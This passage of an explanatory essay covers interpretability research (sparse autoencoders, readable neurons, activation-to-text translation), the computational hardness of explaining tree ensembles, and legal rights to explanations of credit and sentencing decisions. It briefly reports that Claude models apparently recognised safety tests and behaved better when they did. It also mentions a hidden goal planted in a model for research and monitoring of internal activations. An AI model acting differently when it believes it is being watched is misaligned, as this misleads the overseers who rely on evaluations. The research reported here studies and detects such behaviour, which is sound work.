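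The autoencoder is less accurate for a seasonal worker who has recently moved. The two latents each activate at half strength, so the rebuilt values are only half as large as the originals. If the researcher adds a fourth latent, the autoencoder can align it with the direction (0.5, 0.87) and treat "seasonal workers who have moved" as a separate concept. Because the researcher chooses the number of latents, that number does not show how many concepts the network contains.

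In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a language model with a single layer of 512 hidden units (neurons). Some latents responded to DNA sequences, others to Arabic script or legal language. A rater scored how well an interpretation fitted each neuron or latent, without knowing which was which. The median latent scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it.

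Latents can score highly without capturing everything the network uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the values in one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually becomes about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to make the drop in performance look small because they reported it on a linear scale, although late improvements take far more training than early ones. Researchers have no names for the parts of the model's workings that the reconstruction leaves out.

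### Readable latents in random networks

An autoencoder might also find readable latents in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. They compared each trained model with several random versions, including the model before training and a copy in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same average and spread. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word never produced the same input twice.

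They trained autoencoders on all of these and had a language model describe 100 latents from each. The language model then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the latent. In many settings, the descriptions of latents from random networks did about as well as those from trained networks, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was larger in the smallest models than in the largest.

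Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Most words and topics are rare, so they seldom occur together, and a random network may preserve this structure or even add to it. If so, a latent that responds to the word "bank" is easy to describe, but the description reflects a feature of English and almost nothing the network has learned.

In trained networks, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier chess study in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Many people had used high average scores to show that an autoencoder had found what the network learned. The test means that such scores cannot show this, but it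 does not mean that the latents found in trained networks are meaningless.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (December 2025) extended the criticism to other methods in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity because it tested thousands of small regions without allowing for chance findings. Méloux and colleagues argue that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that alter a network's internal values can give plausible explanations of random networks.

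They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives, such as a random network. They also point out that several explanations may fit the same observations equally well, a problem that no random baseline can solve. For example, someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the network with units (a, b) from the one with units (p, q).

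### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, recovering something like the readable program that nobody wrote. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up this aim and now sought partial understanding that helps with specific safety problems.

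The post says near-complete reverse-engineering is still "far out of reach" for several reasons. Superposition can spread a concept over more than one layer. The errors autoencoders make in rebuilding a network's values show no sign of disappearing. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may partly compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the first part did.

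A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active latents. Google DeepMind now regards this as a mistake, because nobody knew how useful a given reduction in reconstruction error was. The team learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a detector built from a few readable latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

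The post's main example of partial understanding comes from Anthropic. In safety tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0 per cent, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the model's internal values, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. They did not need to name individual units, which is a reason to doubt that a network is unusable when its units can't be named, although they already knew what they were looking for.

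Google DeepMind does not rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time, and not all researchers have abandoned autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them a valuable tool.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

All this work assumes that individual neurons are a poor place to look for meaning. In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemantic neurons in *NeuronScope* as widespread and a fundamental difficulty for interpreting language models. In October, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish this view at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the view was mostly wrong.

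Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* begins with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that supplied the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that the network had packed unrelated concepts into one neuron, but Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

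The better evidence comes from an experiment on InceptionV1, a network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that later became common, without changing its size or training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. If superposition were the cause, we would expect smaller networks to mix more unrelated concepts, so this result counts against it as the explanation for InceptionV1. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to store.

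Cammarata gives a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative values separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found that, by its most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in a language model were interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

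The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these count as separate jobs depends on how weak a response must be before the auditor ignores it. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons did not respond strongly to an arbitrary mixture of things. Cammarata advises against treating any of these percentages as precise.

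Cammarata suggests that neurons acquire new meanings by branching out from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Researchers could test this explanation against superposition. In the loan example, swapping the directions for house moves and joint applications wouldn't change the error, so knowing one of a unit's meanings doesn't help people guess the others. If meanings branch, knowing some of them should help people guess the rest. But researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as related, because it is easy to find a link between almost any two things afterwards.

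Other researchers were not convinced. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had co-written the team's post on its change of direction, objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

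Hilton's and Cammarata's figures conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata counts neurons whose activity people can describe, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation people understand. Someone could describe every neuron in a network and still not know how the neurons work together to produce its output.

Follow-up studies support Cammarata on the labels. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can be described concisely and their activity predicted. They included comparisons with random directions, the kind of check Heap and colleagues had asked for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also consider neurons easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. The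 neurons they picked generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks it reasonable to expect some of Goodfire's results to carry over to companies' private models, but notes that nobody outside those companies can check.

The number of neurons involved is harder to overcome. Tigges and colleagues also kept only the most active neurons in each layer of a Qwen model for each token and set the others to zero. With 320 of 4,096 neurons left in each layer, the model's error rose by only 2.9 per cent. But in a model with 40 layers, 320 neurons per layer would still mean 12,800 neurons for a single token, and one answer may contain thousands of tokens.

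inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. If this trend continues, larger models will need longer explanations even if every neuron has a clear label. The linear score with 50,000 weights had the same problem, since a label for each of its inputs would not have made it any shorter.

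### Translating activity into text

Another approach translates a layer's whole state into a sentence or two instead of naming its units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the language model under study. The first learns to turn the values in a layer into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the values from that description alone. Much as in a sparse autoencoder, training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, but a passage of text replaces the list of latents.

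When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions showed cases where the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. The descriptions are much easier to read than thousands of latents, and easier to believe, but the training doesn't explicitly reward accuracy. A description could contain a false detail and still help the second copy rebuild the values, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods.

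Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved its priorities in this direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so the reasons they state may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal values directly. Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

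## How many readable trees make an unreadable ensemble

Each question in a tree ensemble is easy to understand on its own because it compares a feature with a cut-off, such as whether debt payments exceed 35 per cent of income. If people still cannot follow the ensemble, the reason must be the number of trees and how their outputs combine.

### Forests and boosted ensembles

In a random forest, the computer draws each tree's sample of old loans with replacement, so a sample can contain one loan twice and miss another. At each branching point, it also considers only a few randomly chosen features and picks the best question about them. Without this randomness, all the trees would be identical, so a vote would be pointless.

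Boosting builds the trees in sequence. The computer starts with the same prediction for every loan, measures the error on each past loan and trains a small tree to predict these errors. It adds the tree's outputs to the predictions, measures the errors that remain and trains the next tree on those. The final prediction is the starting prediction plus the outputs of all the trees.

Suppose the bank wants to predict what percentage of a loan a customer will repay, and has only four old loans to learn from. The average repayment was 60 per cent, so every prediction starts there.

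| Customer | Income spent on debt | Late payments | Start | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum (equal to the percentage repaid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 60 | +30 | +20 | −10 | 100 |
| B | 20% | 2 | 60 | +30 | −20 | +10 | 80 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 60 | −30 | +20 | +10 | 60 |
| D | 50% | 2 | 60 | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

Tree 1 splits the customers by debt and tree 2 by late payments. After these two trees, the predictions are 110, 70, 50 and 10 per cent, each wrong by 10 percentage points. No single split on debt or late payments reduces these errors, so tree 3 has to split on both.

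Tree 3 only corrects the first two trees, which put A at an impossible 110 per cent and B too low. It takes 10 points away from A, who has the best record, and gives 10 to B, who was late twice. A reader who saw only tree 3 might conclude that late payments are a good sign in customers with little debt. Real boosted ensembles usually add a fraction of each tree's output, which spreads such corrections over hundreds of trees. A boosted tree makes little sense without the trees before it, unlike a tree from a random forest, which is at least a rough loan model in its own right.

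### From three questions to five thousand

Three one-question trees that vote on a loan are easy to read. The first outputs "refuse" if more than 35 per cent of income goes on debt, the second if there were two or more late payments, and the third if the applicant has been in the job for less than two years. The applicant from the linear score example spends 40 per cent of income on debt, made two late payments and has been in the job for four years, so the vote is two to one for refusal. The ensemble amounts to one rule, which is to refuse anyone with at least two of the three warning signs. This applicant could get the loan by removing either of their two warning signs.

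In a forest of 500 trees with up to ten tests on each path, one decision involves up to 5,000 tests. If 310 trees output "refuse", a list of the reasons could contain 3,100 tests. It would not show which of them mattered, because the bank would still refuse the loan if any 59 of those trees had output "approve" instead. Some ensembles are larger. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, tested their software on boosted ensembles of up to 8,000 trees. One, which predicted Californian house prices from only eight features, had 1,000 trees with an average of about 3,700 leaves (end points).

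A large number of trees alone does not make an ensemble unreadable. If each of 500 trees contains a single question, the bank can combine all the trees about late payments into one table, all those about debt into another, and so on. The result is one table per feature, however many trees there are. Trees 1 and 2 in the boosting example reduce to two short tables. Tree 3 does not, because what it adds for late payments depends on the customer's debt. Only trees with more than one question on a path can contain such feature interactions, and hundreds of such trees can contain a great many.

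### Merging the trees

An obvious remedy is to merge the ensemble into a single tree. This means attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, and counting the votes at the end of each path. For the three one-question trees, this gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 leaves. The third question is unnecessary wherever the first two trees agree, so the merged tree needs only six leaves.

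Merging several trees into one can multiply their leaf counts. Three trees of eight leaves each can merge into a tree with 512 leaves, and ten can merge into one with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, although the ten separate trees have only 80 leaves in total.

These figures are upper limits, because many merged paths contradict themselves and can be deleted. A path might, for instance, require debt to be both above 35 and below 20 per cent. Ten trees of eight leaves contain 70 questions, each with a cut-off. If the loan model has only four features, the 70 cut-offs can divide the applicants into at most 18 × 18 × 19 × 19 = 116,964 groups, so the merged tree needs at most that many leaves. Reaching a billion takes many more features, but even 116,964 leaves are too many for anyone to read.

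### Measuring opacity by computing time

Computational complexity allows a more exact comparison. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one type of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its predictions more easily. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper. The editor could tell the author the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, what share of similar papers the journal accepts, or that the software rejects every paper of more than ten pages with a font below 11 points, whatever else is in it.

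This last explanation gives a sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. The minimum sufficient reason is the one with the fewest inputs. In the vote of the three one-question trees, it is the applicant's debt and late payments. Given the current values of both, the bank refuses the loan however long the applicant has been in the job, but neither is enough alone.

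A problem is in the class P if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Doubling the size of the model might multiply the computing time by four or eight. For harder problems, all known methods can take exponential time, so a single extra feature can double the computing time. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible applicants.

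NP contains the problems for which a positive answer is easy to check. If someone claims that two particular changes would get the loan approved, running the model once is enough to check the claim. coNP contains the problems for which a negative answer is easy to check, because a single counterexample refutes the claim. For instance, if another possible applicant with the same debt and late payments would get the loan, those two features are not a sufficient reason for the refusal. In Σ₂ᵖ, even checking a proposed answer can be a coNP problem. #P contains counting problems, such as how many possible applicants the model would refuse. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. Efficient methods for the complete problems of coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P are at least as unlikely as for those of NP.

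Barceló and colleagues proved the single-model results in the table below. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for ensembles that vote.

| Question about one prediction | One tree | One linear model | One neural network | Ensemble of trees or of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
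| What is the smallest change that alters the outcome? | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| What is the minimum sufficient reason? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many possible inputs get a given outcome? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear model, the minimum sufficient reason is easy to find. The computer ranks the features by how strongly their present values support the outcome, then fixes them in that order until even the worst values of the remaining features can't change the outcome. For a tree, it is easy to check whether a proposed set of features is sufficient: delete every branch that conflicts with their values and see whether the remaining leaves all give the same outcome. But finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even for one tree. For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues show that, under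 some further assumptions, finding the smallest change to the input that alters the outcome is harder with 36 layers than with six.

The last two columns are identical. By this measure, an ensemble of readable models that vote is as opaque as a neural network. Voting among neural networks doesn't add this difficulty, because several networks side by side, with one more layer to count the votes, form a single larger network.

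An ensemble can be hard to analyse even when every tree in it is small. Bassan and colleagues' proof starts from a logical formula that is true if any one of its n clauses is true. Each clause becomes a small tree, and n − 1 further trees always output "yes". Since n votes out of 2n − 1 are a majority, a single "yes" from a clause tree is enough to make the ensemble output "yes". A formula with 250 clauses of three conditions each becomes 499 trees, none with more than three questions on a path. Finding out whether this ensemble ever outputs "no" is as hard as finding out whether the formula can be false.

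### Two linear models and a few trees

If the base models are linear, two of them are enough to make an ensemble hard to read. Suppose a bank's form has four boxes worth 3, 5, 9 and 14 points, and an applicant may tick any of them. One linear model approves totals below 17, the other approves totals above 17, and a split vote counts as approval. The pair therefore refuses only applicants with exactly 17 points, which they can reach with 3 + 14 or 3 + 5 + 9. If both models used 16 instead of 17, the pair would approve everybody, because no combination of boxes adds up to 16.

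The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. It is NP-complete, and a list of 60 numbers has more than a billion billion combinations. Bassan and colleagues use this problem to show that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for an ensemble of just two linear models. With five models, finding the minimum sufficient reason reaches Σ₂ᵖ.

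In a single linear model every feature has a worst value, so a computer can set all the free features to their worst values at once. In the example, a ticked box counts against the applicant in one model and for the applicant in the other, so no value is the worst in every case, and the computer may have to try combinations. The inputs to the income network lost their fixed effect in the same way. However, the subset-sum problem is hard only for numbers with many digits. With points as small as these, a computer can go through the boxes one by one and keep a list of the totals reached so far, which stays short.

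Each tree has a limited number of leaves, and every applicant ends in one leaf of each tree. To check whether some of an applicant's features are a sufficient reason for the decision, a computer can go through every combination of one leaf per tree, discard the contradictory ones and count the votes in the rest. For k trees with m leaves each, there are mᵏ combinations. With eight leaves per tree, that is 512 combinations for three trees, about a billion for ten, and a number with 452 digits for 500.

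For any fixed number of trees, the work grows only as a power of the trees' size. Bassan and colleagues therefore count ensembles with few trees as tractable for most of these questions, except finding the minimum sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. They conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. This advice is doubtful for human readers. A computer can quickly check the million combinations of leaves from two 1,000-leaf trees, but few people could read even one of those trees.

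### Hard to compute and hard to understand

Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They point out that their results concern only the worst case and depend on which questions one picks. They also note that their definition leaves out human understanding, which most others refer to.

In some cases the measure clearly doesn't match how well a person can understand a model. The linear score with 50,000 weights does well on the measure because a computer can rank 50,000 numbers in a moment, but its minimum sufficient reason might contain 20,000 features. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees, yet a person can follow a tree with seven questions at a glance, and a computer would need to try at most 128 sets of features.

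For large trees, even approximating the shortest sufficient reason can be infeasible. In *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, Kozachinskiy (2023) studies a looser kind of sufficient reason, which has to preserve the outcome only for most values of the other features. He proves that no efficient method can always distinguish trees where a few features almost guarantee the outcome from trees where even a weak guarantee takes nearly all of them, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. People can often manage without the shortest reason, though, because the path an applicant takes through a tree is always a sufficient reason, and it is readable if it is short.

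A forest offers no such substitute, because the corresponding list is the 3,100 tests. Hardness is therefore more informative about ensembles than about single trees. If a computer cannot find a short reason in a practical amount of time, a person reading the trees is unlikely to find one either. But an explanation that is quick to compute may still be too long to read.

A worst-case result does not show that any particular forest is too hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues cite several projects that translate tree ensembles into logical formulas or optimisation problems and pass them to general-purpose solvers. These can succeed on a given forest even if no method is fast on all of them. The resulting explanation may still not help the reader, because, as Kozachinskiy notes, strict sufficient reasons are usually too large in practice.

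### Why Shapley values for trees are fast

Bassan and colleagues also show that Shapley values, which divide an output among the features, are #P-hard to compute for a voting ensemble. But widely used software computes them for large tree ensembles in well under a second.

The fast methods explain the summed score, before a cut-off turns it into a decision. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its parts, so the computer can calculate the values for each tree separately and add them up. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) notes that all the algorithms then in use for ensembles worked this way. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the running time of the standard method, TreeSHAP, grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 1,024 leaves each and a depth of ten, that is about 51 million steps.

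*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports timings for ensembles of 100 to 300 trees trained to classify texts. TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds to explain each prediction, and Linear TreeShap took between 7 and 87 milliseconds. Wettenstein and colleagues have since extended XGBoost, a popular program for boosting, with a method up to ten times as fast as TreeSHAP.

A vote cannot be split up like this. Suppose an applicant has all three warning signs and the baseline is an applicant with none. Each sign adds one vote for refusal, whatever the others are. But it changes the decision only if exactly one of the other two is already present, and no single tree contains that information. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that common versions of the Shapley value take polynomial time to compute for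 a summed tree score but are intractable for an ensemble that outputs a class by voting.

The same divide exists within a single linear model. Computing Shapley values takes only simple multiplications for the model's score but is #P-complete for its yes-or-no decision. The fast methods and the hardness results therefore concern different outputs. An applicant given the fast values learns what lowered the score, but may still not know which features were enough for the refusal.

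When a feature counts as absent, the most common fast version follows both branches of any question about it and weights them by the share of training loans that went each way. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

For example, suppose a tree refuses applicants who have both high debt and late payments. Of 100 old loans, 40 had both, 40 had neither, 10 had only high debt and 10 had only late payments. If the tree checks debt first, a refused applicant gets a value of 0.45 for debt and 0.15 for late payments. If it checks late payments first, the values swap, although both versions of the tree refuse the same people.

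A slower version fills in absent features from a reference set of real loans and gives each feature 0.3 whichever question comes first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions disagree whenever features are correlated, as debt and late payments are here. Another version uses only the loans that match the applicant on the features that are present. Marzouk and colleagues list computing it from a dataset as NP-hard for a single tree.

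### Explaining the whole model instead of one decision

All the questions in the table concern one prediction. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared them with questions about a whole model, such as which features are enough to determine the outcome for every possible applicant. For a tree, the smallest such set is easy to find, even though finding the minimum sufficient reason for one prediction is NP-complete. For linear models, the question about one prediction is the easier one. But a feature can be left out of the whole-model set only if it never affects the outcome, so the set may include nearly every feature in the model.

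Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax this requirement and treat many types of explanation as a single problem. The task is always to find a small set of features that meets a chosen threshold, such as a 90 per cent chance that the outcome stays the same when the other features vary. To explain the whole model, they average this chance over all applicants, which makes the problem much easier.

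Suppose a model approves only applicants who have been in their job for a long time and have no late payments, and the four combinations of these features are equally common. It refuses an applicant who has been in their job for a long time but has late payments. With no features fixed, 75 per cent of applicants are refused. Fixing the long time in the job lowers this to 50 per cent, because that feature counts in the applicant's favour. Fixing the late payments as well raises it to 100 per cent. If we repeat this for every applicant and average the percentages who get the same outcome as them, the figures are 62.5, 75 and 100 per cent.

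Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this average never falls when another feature is fixed. A computer can therefore find a set of features for the whole model by starting with all of them and removing one at a time for as long as the average stays above the chosen level. On a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks and tree ensembles. No more features can be removed from the resulting set, though a different set may be smaller. If the features are independent, a similar procedure finds a set whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest possible.

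It is NP-hard even to find a set of features that explains a single prediction by a neural network or tree ensemble and from which no feature can be removed without losing the explanation. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest one's size, even when the dataset contains only one example.

These results are more useful to the bank's examiner than to the refused applicant. The examiner can find a set of features that largely determines the forest's decisions on past loans, though some models have an enormous number of equally valid sets. The guarantee also covers only the dataset, so the forest could still treat a rare combination of features in an unexpected way. The applicant wants to know about one decision, and the problem remains hard for single decisions.

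## Transparency: finding out how a decision was reached

Besides the refused applicant, a loan officer, an auditor or a court may want to know how the bank reached its decision.

| Who asks | What they need to find out | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Whether the data were right, what counted against them, and what they could change or challenge | The data and the reasons for one decision |
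| Loan officer | Whether the output makes sense for this applicant | The reasons, and the model's known weaknesses |
| Auditor | Whether the model treats some groups unlawfully | Many past decisions and the ability to run the model |
| Court | Whether the bank's account is true and the decision lawful | The bank's account and a way to check it |

The applicant and the court depend most on what the bank tells them.

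### One refusal and two models

The linear score gave the applicant 33 points, seven short of the 40 needed. If the bank hands over the five numbers in the score, the applicant can check every step. But to name the main reason for the refusal, the bank must still choose whom to compare the applicant with, because points count as lost only in comparison with someone else's. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on credit applications, lets lenders compare a refused applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose the averages are as follows.

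| | Refused applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Income | +15 | +16 | +20 |
| Income spent on debt | −20 | −18 | −12.5 |
| Late payments | −20 | −10 | −15 |
| Years in the job | +8 | +4 | +10 |
| Total | 33 | 42 | 52.5 |

The applicant loses most on late payments (10 points) when compared with people who only just passed, but most on debt (7.5 points) when compared with everyone. Both answers are correct, and anyone with the table can see why they differ.

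Suppose the bank instead uses the forest of 500 trees, and 310 of them output "refuse". There is no column of points to give the applicant, so the bank has to reconstruct the reasons with a post-hoc method. It still has to choose a comparison, as well as the method and its settings. The applicant receives a list that looks much like the one from the linear score, but there is no simple sum to check it against.

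### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

People often cite COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example of a black box. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the details as a trade secret. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of reoffending. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that nobody could test the accuracy of a score whose workings were secret.

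In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his COMPAS score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ruled that judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing the scores must warn judges that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

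Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the conditions of release, and problems with education and work. As described, the score is linear, like the bank's, but the guide leaves out the weights. The obstacle is therefore deliberate secrecy, which Burrell separates from other forms of opacity. A defendant could calculate the score on paper if Northpointe published the weights, though publishing them would help very little if the score came from a network with 10,701 weights.

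Secrecy can do serious harm even when a model is simple. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after receiving a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers on the form but, without the weights, could not show how much it had raised his score. Disclosing the weights would have solved that problem. Finding out whether the score predicted reoffending well or treated groups fairly would still have required comparing scores with what defendants later did.

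### The right to an explanation in the EU

When a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives the people affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a right to contest the decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) still concluded that the GDPR contained no general right to one.

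In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument where decisions are fully automated. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, it told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

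The Court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse on the grounds that the process is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that Austrian law could not generally deny people access in such cases, as it had done. Under this procedure, a judge could at least have looked at the weights in Loomis's case.

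Like *Loomis*, the case seems to have been about secrecy more than complexity. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which everyone receives the same value. That sounds like an ordinary points table. The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", but a bank that uses a deep network may know only patterns it has reconstructed afterwards, rather than any principles. The Court did not have to decide the difficult question of whether such a reconstruction is enough.

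Other rules extend the right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A lender therefore cannot avoid the GDPR simply by having an employee sign off on the score. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, goes further by giving consumers a right to a clear explanation, human intervention and a review whenever a credit assessment involves any automated processing of personal data.

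The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. Article 13 requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the businesses that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the business that made it, even if an employee was involved. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

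Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scores, but it did not postpone Article 86. People have formally had the Article 86 right since August, but it may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. Older models may be exempt for longer. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a type of system already on the market by the new date takes on no additional obligations until its design changes significantly. For now, the GDPR and the credit directive are more useful than the AI Act to a borrower who is refused credit in the EU.

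### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used deep networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, as Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* explains. The reasons must be specific, so it isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender with a complicated model has to reduce the model's behaviour to a very short list.

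The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest item on the sample form is not enough if that is not the real reason. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that lenders remained responsible even when another company supplied the model.

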